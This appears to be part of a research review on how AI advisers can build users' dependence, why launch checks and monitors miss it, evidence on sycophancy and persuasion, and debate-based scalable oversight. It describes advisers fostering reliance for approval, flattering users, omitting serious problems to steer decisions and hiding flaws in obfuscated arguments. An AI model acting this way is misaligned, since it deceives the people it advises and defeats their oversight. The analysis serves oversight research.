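In a 15-round session at g = 0.95, a dependence-building message in the first round adds 0.097 to the adviser's reward over the 14 later rounds, slightly less than the adviser loses by sending it. With 16 rounds it adds 0.102, so sending it becomes the best strategy. The same adviser with the same reward can therefore behave well in short relationships and badly in long ones. The exact switching point matters less, because the adviser gains almost nothing by switching there and other figures would make the switch come earlier or later.

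Training that rewards approval over long relationships could favour the same behaviour in a language model, even if nobody intends it and the model isn't scheming or doing these calculations. Oberman regards sycophancy as the visible form of this incentive.

### What the person loses

In the example, the person can do a hard task that they value at 1 or an easier one that they value at 0. Without the adviser, they would always do the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easier one in both of its main messages. Once e is 0.47, the person does the hard task in only about 53% of rounds.

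An adviser might also recommend the hard task every time. The person would then do it in every round, exactly as they would have done alone. But the most they could guarantee themselves, if the adviser started giving the worst possible advice, would still be 0.53 per round. Oberman counts this lost guarantee as a loss of control, and then subtracts a credit for an adviser that actually helps:

> total loss = harm from past steering + lost guarantee − credit for help

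With the kind adviser, the lost guarantee and the credit are both 0.47 per round, so the total is zero. If its advice led to better results than the person could have achieved alone, the total could be negative.

People who care mainly about results, as Bentham's Bulldog does, might look only at the total and see no problem. Oberman draws on a different tradition in political philosophy, in which people count as unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. The lost guarantee should worry a ministry on either view, because companies often replace their models. Officials who learned to trust a good adviser may follow its successor before anyone knows whether it is also good.

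### Why a check at launch fails

Suppose inspectors test the company's model before the ministry adopts it. Officials follow only 2% of its recommendations, so the inspectors certify that no single message can change the probability of a decision by more than 2 percentage points. This is true on the day of the test, but once officials follow 47% of the recommendations, a single message can change that probability by 47 points.

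Repeating the check doesn't help if the inspectors compare each message's effect with the current reliance level. In the model, a message can never shift behaviour by more than that level, so every message passes. Inspectors who kept comparing each effect with the original 2% would notice the change, but they would be monitoring the relationship as it developed, which Oberman's result about launch checks doesn't cover.

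Looking for suspicious recommendations may not work either. A message can build dependence while recommending what the person already planned to do. For example, the adviser could warmly praise an official's plan and suggest that the official run the next one by it too. A monitor designed to flag messages that change decisions would miss this message.

Oberman proves that no check based only on the starting reliance level can rule out an almost total loss of control, because the starting level doesn't show how long the relationship will last or how heavily later approval will count. Testing the model in short conversations has the same weakness. With g at 0.95, an evaluator who ran thousands of 15-round sessions would never see this adviser build dependence, and the ministry might then use it for a year.

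### A cap on reliance

A cap on e that the adviser can't raise is one safeguard that does provide a guarantee. In the two-task example, a cap of 0.05 means the person can always do what they value in at least 95% of rounds. A ministry might try to enforce a cap by requiring officials to decide most cases before seeing any advice.

A cap on how often officials follow an AI's advice protects people much less when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an adviser recommends the same irreversible step every round, and officials have a 5% chance of taking it each time. The chance that they have taken the step is 51% after 14 rounds and 95% after 60, even though they never exceed the cap. For irreversible decisions, a government would do better to keep the choice away from the adviser, or to require several independent approvals, than to rely on a cap.

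The general guarantee is also weaker than the simple example suggests, because one bad choice can spoil many later rounds. Oberman shows that someone who sticks to their own best plan loses at most the cap divided by (1 − g)², while the most anyone could lose is 1 ÷ (1 − g). When g is 0.95 and the cap is 5%, these limits are equal, so the theorem provides no guarantee. Lowering the cap to 1% limits the loss to a fifth of the maximum.

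A cap this tight limits good influence as much as bad, so users would lose most of the benefit of a good adviser. In the earlier example of familiar questions, a user who followed the adviser on a random 5% of them would get only about 710 out of 1,000 right, instead of 950. An adviser whose influence is below the cap may also still gain by building reliance up to the limit.

Someone also has to enforce the cap. Oberman notes that the enforcers probably use AI advisers themselves, so a cap that works for one person may not hold across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar worry.

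### A memory reset

The other safeguard is to end the relationship regularly and start again. If a reset returns reliance to zero at least every 15 rounds, the adviser in Oberman's example has no reason to build dependence, because it never gains back what it gave up to build it. A cap leaves the adviser with a reason to build dependence but limits what it can achieve by doing so.

Users keep their habits when a company erases an AI adviser's memory, so a minister who trusts the adviser on Monday will probably still trust it in a new chat on Tuesday. In the model, a reset restores the person's own reliance level, but Oberman warns that influence can stay high if users start each session already trusting the adviser. Resetting reliance in practice might require officials to work without the adviser for some weeks, or hand a case to colleagues who have never used it.

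Clearing the model's memory could still help if its developers also reward approval only within a single short session. Training would then not reward the model for reliance that carries over into later sessions. But the ministry can't tell from a chat window whether the developers train the model this way.

Resets also have drawbacks. Officials would have to explain the background each time, and the adviser couldn't remember what it had recommended or what had happened as a result. During a long negotiation, that could make its advice much worse. A reset also can't reverse past decisions, and neither safeguard restores skills that people have lost, so people who stop following the adviser may still decide badly on their own.

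### How realistic is the model?

Oberman chose these figures to make the example clear and didn't estimate them from real users. Changing some of them would change the result considerably. If reliance faded by 5% each round, the threshold for g would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, and the adviser with a g of 0.95 would never build dependence. Regular work without the adviser might help reliance fade.

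The incentive also depends on reliant users rating answers higher than other people do. Otherwise, the adviser would gain nothing by making users dependent. LawZero proposes a model that is never rewarded for its users' approval, and such a model should not have the incentive either.

However, people could become dependent even if the adviser has no incentive to make them so. In the model, the most helpful answer builds no reliance, but in the driving example, the driver stops checking because the directions are usually right. If each good answer had an h of 0.005 and reliance never faded, the user would follow 63% of the advice after 200 rounds, even without flattery. Scientist AI could have this effect too, and its honest mistakes would then do more damage because fewer people would be checking.

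In the model, reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. A driver who follows the assistant's directions into a lake will probably trust it less afterwards, but officials may get no such warning when its advice on a hard-to-check question is wrong.

A single reliance level also hides differences between tasks. Officials might follow 90% of the advice on routine correspondence and 5% on treaties, or the reverse, and the average would be much the same. Oberman's model also assumes that what a person wants never changes. Long use of an adviser could change what people want, and they might then not object to where it had led them.

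The most questionable assumption is that people never use advice to form their own plans. In the model, they either follow the advice or carry on as if they hadn't read it. But in Oberman's own example, a real driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

This omission makes the model too pessimistic about people who want information more than instructions. The person in the model can already see the whole situation, so advice can't teach them anything. But a minister might learn from her adviser that the company tested its successors only on short tasks, and then decide for herself to demand longer tests. She would have more control over the decision than before, without having followed a recommendation. Oberman proves that a person who can also base their choices on past messages can guarantee themselves at least as much as one who can't. It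 is still an open question whether that person's guarantee falls steadily as reliance rises.

But the omission also hides the danger that an adviser can mislead people through what it tells them, even if they never follow its recommendations. Suppose it knows of ten serious problems with the company's application and mentions only the two that are easy to fix. The minister rejects its advice to approve at once, demands that the company fix both problems, and then approves. She would say she had made up her own mind. Her reliance level, measured by how often she follows recommendations, would be low, so a cap on it would not have protected her.

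A ministry could measure part of this by having officials write down their decision before and after reading the advice. Comparing the two would show how often the advice changed a decision, including when officials came up with a plan the adviser hadn't suggested. It wouldn't show whether the change was for the better, because to judge that, someone would have to know about the eight problems the adviser left out.

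## How people respond to AI advice in practice

Oberman's model assumes that people follow an adviser more often the longer they use it. Surveys and experiments give some idea of what people do with AI advice, but nearly all study ordinary users rather than ministers.

### Who asks for advice

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% use one every day. One in five uses chatbots for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so many people also get AI answers without asking for them.

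Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report on a survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. Between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on each of five public topics, including elections, health and the law. On most topics they trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more. The respondents came from an online panel, and 93% had tried a chatbot. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, the national figure was 58%, so the respondents probably use and trust AI more than most people do.

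Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude and found that users asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what they should do, in about 6% of them. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these requests.

There is much less evidence about people in power. Enock and Margetts cite research showing that many UK public-sector workers used generative AI by 2024, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that members of the House of Commons appear to use it to help write speeches. Neither finding shows how often a minister or chief executive changes a decision because of AI advice.

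Staff at AI companies have been more open about their dependence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing that researchers and engineers "are rapidly increasing their dependence on the models even to perceive the world". In the eight-week example, researchers and engineers like these would be answering the ministry's questions.

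### Do people follow the advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a topic such as their health with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and 60% followed the advice even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice didn't improve their well-being.

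These are self-reports, and some people may have planned to do what the AI advised anyway. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. Participants choose how to invest a pension, see an AI recommendation and can then revise their choice. The recommendation varies at random, so researchers can measure its effect by comparing groups. For example, if the AI recommends putting 60% into shares to one group and 40% to another, the advice differs by 20 percentage points. If the groups' final portfolios differ by 10 points, participants have followed half of the difference in advice. A ministry could run the same test on its officials with low-stakes cases.

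*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This tendency helps protect users from arguments they can recognise as bad, but a capable adviser will rarely make such arguments.

### Open and covert persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

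For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The third experiment tested professional canvassers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |
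| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

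The AI systems won largely by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Those claims had about the same association with persuasion whether or not they were accurate, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. Finnveden hoped that AI would be much better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. These results are correlations, but they suggest that he can't count on the audience to give truths that advantage.

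When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual, hidden persuasion. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

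Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved it by 0.49 points. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by about 1 point after the covert argument, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to create openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among the people it reached, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less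 willing to keep using it.

In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, which should reassure anyone who fears that an AI company could quietly turn an election. It is much less reassuring for a ministry considering an application from the company, because officials would bring up the application themselves and discuss it at length. The AI adviser could then discuss the application openly and hide only its own slant.

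In a test closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present either a positive or a balanced view. The positive version moved opinion about half as far as the open conversation about basic income did, and more than half of its effect remained three weeks later.

Weekly surveys found no sign that the covert effect grew, which counts against the idea that small nudges steadily add up. However, the surveys tracked opinion on one policy, whereas Oberman's model concerns people's general habit of following the adviser. Also, an approval signed after a persuasive conversation remains in force even after the signer's opinion drifts back.

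### When people stop checking

Users often judge an answer by features that are easy to see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on oversight and describes studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers took similar shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan.

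*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how people respond when AI advice is wrong. The 3,132 participants were asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong.

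In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. AI reduced how often people declined by about as much when its answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

The participants' trust in the AI was understandable, since they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. They presumably relied on their experience of chatbots that usually get such things right. A ministry could make the same mistake with an adviser whose good record comes from answering other kinds of questions. It is more worrying that participants almost stopped saying they didn't know, because that may be the right answer to several of the ministry's questions.

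### Flattery and approval

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models over less sycophantic ones. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), however, trust rose as an AI's replies went from critical to neutral or mildly approving, then fell once they became obvious flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary AI scored an average of 4.26 for trust, while a version designed to be objective scored 3.73. The objective version was also much more likely to reduce users' confidence, as a good adviser should when they are wrong. Officials may therefore most like an adviser that leans slightly towards what they already think, and they would find that bias hard to notice.

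Agreeable advice can also change whom people turn to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI, for three weeks. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Feeling understood explained much of the difference, but greater certainty did not.

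Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations it studied in which users sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. So if an official disagrees with an AI adviser and it changes its answer, that doesn't prove the objection was sound. Developers can reduce the problem. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, although Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from new training data. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model graded the conversations.

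Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They said a conversation had "disempowerment potential" if it could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Deference alone didn't count, nor did losing a skill the person no longer needed.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. In these cases, the AI endorsed what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely, much more often than it invented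 facts, which it seldom did.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they said they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A ministry that judged its adviser by officials' satisfaction could therefore miss false beliefs that the officials had adopted.

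### Losing the skill to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that found a similar effect among programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they didn't work significantly faster.

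The programmers were learning something new, so these experiments don't show that experts lose skills they already have. But everyone at the ministry is new to judging AI systems that design their successors. If officials let the adviser interpret safety test results for them from the start, they may never learn to do it themselves.

### When advice helps

AI advice can also correct people's mistakes. Velez and colleagues report that, across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This was somewhat larger than the shift in opinion on basic income produced by the open conversation in their own study. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether people ended up better informed depended largely on which side the AI argued for.

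*Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes a similar split in professional work. AI improved people's performance in fields they knew, but increased failures on complex tasks where they struggled to check its output. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis of many experiments, which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decisions where one was much better than the other. As in the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar questions, people do worse when they overrule a better adviser or follow a worse one, so advice helps only if they can tell whether the adviser is better than they are.

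### What might help

One remedy is to have people form their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer first. Other designs slow users down so that they examine an answer more carefully. Yang and Ma object that such designs often rely on users to notice when a question is beyond their knowledge. They propose giving the AI a profile of what each user knows, so that it can intervene where the user knows little. In their pilot, a model given a computer specialist's profile intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. The pilot tested only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether people would make better decisions.

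Stating uncertainty should help too, since false precision was one of the main ways Claude risked misleading people. But users may not reward it. The objective AI in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* lowered people's confidence and got worse ratings, so a company that competes for users has some reason to make its adviser sound certain.

Rewarding accuracy can reduce people's use of AI and improve their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Among participants with access to AI, those paid this way consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those who weren't, and got 17% of their answers right rather than 10%. People without AI or payment got 28% right. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an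 automated system more carefully.

A simpler measure may be to make the adviser slower and briefer. In the persuasion experiments, limiting the AI to human speed and length cut its effect on opinion by about 4 points. Officials could ask for the three most important claims and check those before asking for more. These limits would also weaken good arguments, and an adviser could still choose three misleading claims.

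Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter check for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it, so the audit tests understanding directly:

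1. Independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models.
2. The people responsible explain it to the auditors without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. Between them, they must understand all its key aspects.
3. If they fail, they pause the work and any release that depends on it until they can show that they understand it.
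4. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

Nobody has yet measured whether these audits work. The case for them rests partly on the 1996 experiment and partly on an analysis of leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown while people write fewer review comments per line.

Auditing a sample could catch a team that has lost track of much of its work. Suppose auditors pick 5% of contributions at random and a team doesn't understand 30% of what it produces. Each contribution then has a 1.5% chance of being audited and failing, and the chance of at least one failure in 50 contributions is about 53%. But any single contribution has only a 5% chance of being audited, so auditors would need to seek out the most dangerous ones. Staff could also prepare for audits by having the AI explain its work, and they would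 then repeat any mistake in its explanation.

A ministry could use the same test on itself. Before ministers approve the application, an official would have to explain the case for approval to outside questioners without the adviser's help, and the decision would wait if the official couldn't. The test for the company's own staff would be easier, because Bodkin and colleagues wouldn't require them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, given that nobody fully understands how advanced models work inside. The staff could therefore pass their audit without knowing why the successor behaves as it does, which is what the ministry would most like to know.

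## Methods that let a weaker judge check a stronger adviser

Officials who can't find the mistakes in an adviser's answer may still recognise a mistake once someone points to it. Most methods of scalable oversight rely on this difference. They use AI systems to break a hard question into smaller ones that a judge can answer. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right.

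### Critique

In critique, a second model looks for faults in the adviser's answer, and the judge decides whether the faults are real. Suppose the company's model reports that the successors passed 400 safety tests, and a critic points out that 60 of those tests also appear in the successors' training data. An official who could not have designed the tests can still check those 60 against the training data.

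*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics. The paper's own experiments suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims.

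When a critic finds nothing, the judge learns little unless the critic would probably have found a fault if there were one. Suppose 30% of answers like the one being judged contain a serious fault, and the critic catches 80% of such faults and never invents any. If it reports nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 8%. If the critic is instead a copy of the adviser that shares most of its blind spots and catches only 20% of serious faults, the chance falls only to about 26%.

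### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a large question into parts that a person can check. For example, the question of whether the tests show that the successors are safe to run might be split into three: whether staff ran the tests as described, whether the successors could recognise a test, and whether the tests covered the most dangerous abilities. Each of these can be split again until every part is small enough for an official to settle in an afternoon.

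The judge also has to confirm that the parts, taken together, are enough to support the conclusion. If the list of parts leaves out a danger, the conclusion can be wrong even when every part is right. Small errors also accumulate. If a judge has a 99% chance of being right about each part, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all of 100 parts is only 37%.

Length is another problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument people can check may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning, and sometimes too long for the system to write out at all. The judge can therefore look at only some parts of such an argument. In debate, two AI systems choose those parts by arguing against each other.

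### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

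"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. They stop when neither has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the answer, not every fact about beaches and temperatures. A system that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has abandoned its answer.

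Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent only has to expose one flaw. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge.

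Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. A trained model could then answer questions without an opponent, having learned that dishonest answers lose debates. A ministry can't tell from an answer whether this training worked, so it would probably learn more from a live debate, where officials can read the objections themselves.

### Finding one error in 1,024 steps

A long calculation shows why a liar might be at a disadvantage. Suppose the company's model supports its application with a calculation of 1,024 steps, each applying a fixed rule to the previous result. Step 700 contains an error, so the final figure is wrong. An official can check one step but has no time to check them all.

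The adviser states its result halfway through, after step 512. The opponent has done the calculation too and agrees with that figure, so the error must come later. The adviser then states its result after step 768. The opponent disputes this one, so the error lies somewhere in steps 513 to 768. They keep halving the disputed stretch:

| Round | Steps still in dispute | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
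| 1 | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 700 | 1 |

Both sides now accept the result after step 699 and disagree about step 700. The official works out that single step and learns which side is right. A calculation of about a million steps would need only 20 rounds.

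An adviser with a wrong answer can't hide the error by lying about a halfway figure. The calculation it reports starts from an agreed input and ends in that wrong answer, so at least one step must break the rule. A dishonest opponent also fails, because if the adviser's calculation is right, the opponent ends up disputing a correct step.

This procedure needs steps with only one right result. If the calculation used random numbers, two honest systems could get different figures after step 512. The procedure also needs an opponent that can work out the correct figure at every halfway point.

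Irving and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to show how much a limited judge could decide. Their judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can solve within that time. If someone proposes an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. By judging a debate between perfect players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

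The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to match it fully. Still, the result shows that a judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what the judge can supervise.

### Making honesty affordable

In the 2018 proof, the honest side may need an impossible amount of computing to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even if the liar's computing power is unlimited. The honest side needs little more computing than solving the problem would take. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. These debates can also handle judgements that vary at random, as when two sensible people read the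 same sentence differently.

One of the paper's examples is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. People don't have time to read every contract a model drafts during training, but in a doubly-efficient debate, an opposing model would direct them to a small, fixed number of sentences.

The guarantee holds only if the adviser writes out its whole argument in a form that people could check given enough time. Arguments about a contract or a calculation can meet this condition much more easily than arguments about a proposed arms moratorium, which rest on guesses about a rival.

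Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the debate is about a calculation made of 1,024 logic gates, each of which turns two binary digits (0s or 1s) into one. The adviser writes down every gate's output, and the opponent names one gate whose output it says is wrong. The judge reads 13 digits, of which ten identify the gate and three give its two inputs and claimed output. Ten digits are enough to pick out any of 1,024 gates, and a calculation a thousand times as large would need only about ten more digits.

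These numbers assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. A binary digit is also much smaller than most human judgements. An official could take a week to decide whether a safety test was realistic, and the formula would count that verdict as one digit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and did not have a solution.

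In the standard example, an adviser claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The adviser divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can tell that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess which range to challenge. The adviser then divides that range into ten more, and this repeats until a single number is left. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the adviser wins, even though both systems could tell from the start that the original claim was false.

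The judge can't solve this problem by siding with any opponent who insists that there must be a flaw, because a dishonest opponent could say that about every long argument. A ministry could easily face the same problem. The company's model might list 200 ways the successors could cause harm, with a plausible reason why each won't happen. The opponent might know from experience that such lists nearly always contain a mistake, yet be unable to find the one in this list.

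### Betting on the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, the prover, splits its claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The two systems repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the last one. The prover gets a larger reward the further the estimates are from the truth, provided it correctly says whether they are too high or too low.

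Suppose exactly one of the ten claims about ranges is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator assigns a 90% chance to each claim being true, but a 0% chance to all ten being true. The prover can't exploit these estimates, because it will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can achieve this on average with computing power comparable to the prover's.

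An honest prover can count on winning only if it can answer the questions it splits its claim into, and if its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion:

> chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of a large number of drug trials found that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the conclusion that most of them did. If a conclusion requires 100 separate claims all to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each claim could overturn the conclusion. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

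The prover must lose when a true claim has no stable argument, because the method can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one. This bias towards rejecting claims is sensible when the claim is "these successors are safe", but much less reassuring when it is a warning that depends on a long chain of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. The opponent can win by showing that the adviser's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks one part of the argument, using probabilities it works out from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

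Suppose the adviser says that 66 of 99 published papers support its claim, and everyone has agreed to go by the majority. If most of the papers don't support the claim, at most 49 do, so the adviser must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a paper the adviser is wrong about. If the adviser had claimed only 50 supporting papers, being wrong about one would overturn the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The opponent would then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

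If each paper's support rests on another 99 items, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 items at the bottom. With a one-in-four chance at each of the three levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. A person would have to make 190 judgements instead of nearly a million. This guarantee holds for every individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgements, without any information about how people reach them.

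A ministry may have access to only one capable model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops ways to check a single AI system through a series of questions, without a second system arguing against it. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work if the result would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or if the judgements have a particular mathematical structure. Officials could rarely be sure that their questions meet either condition.

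### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

The proofs assume that the judge's answers are correct or vary only at random. Real judges also make systematic errors. Even if a judge is wrong about only 1% of small questions, a dishonest debater can try to steer every argument toward those questions.

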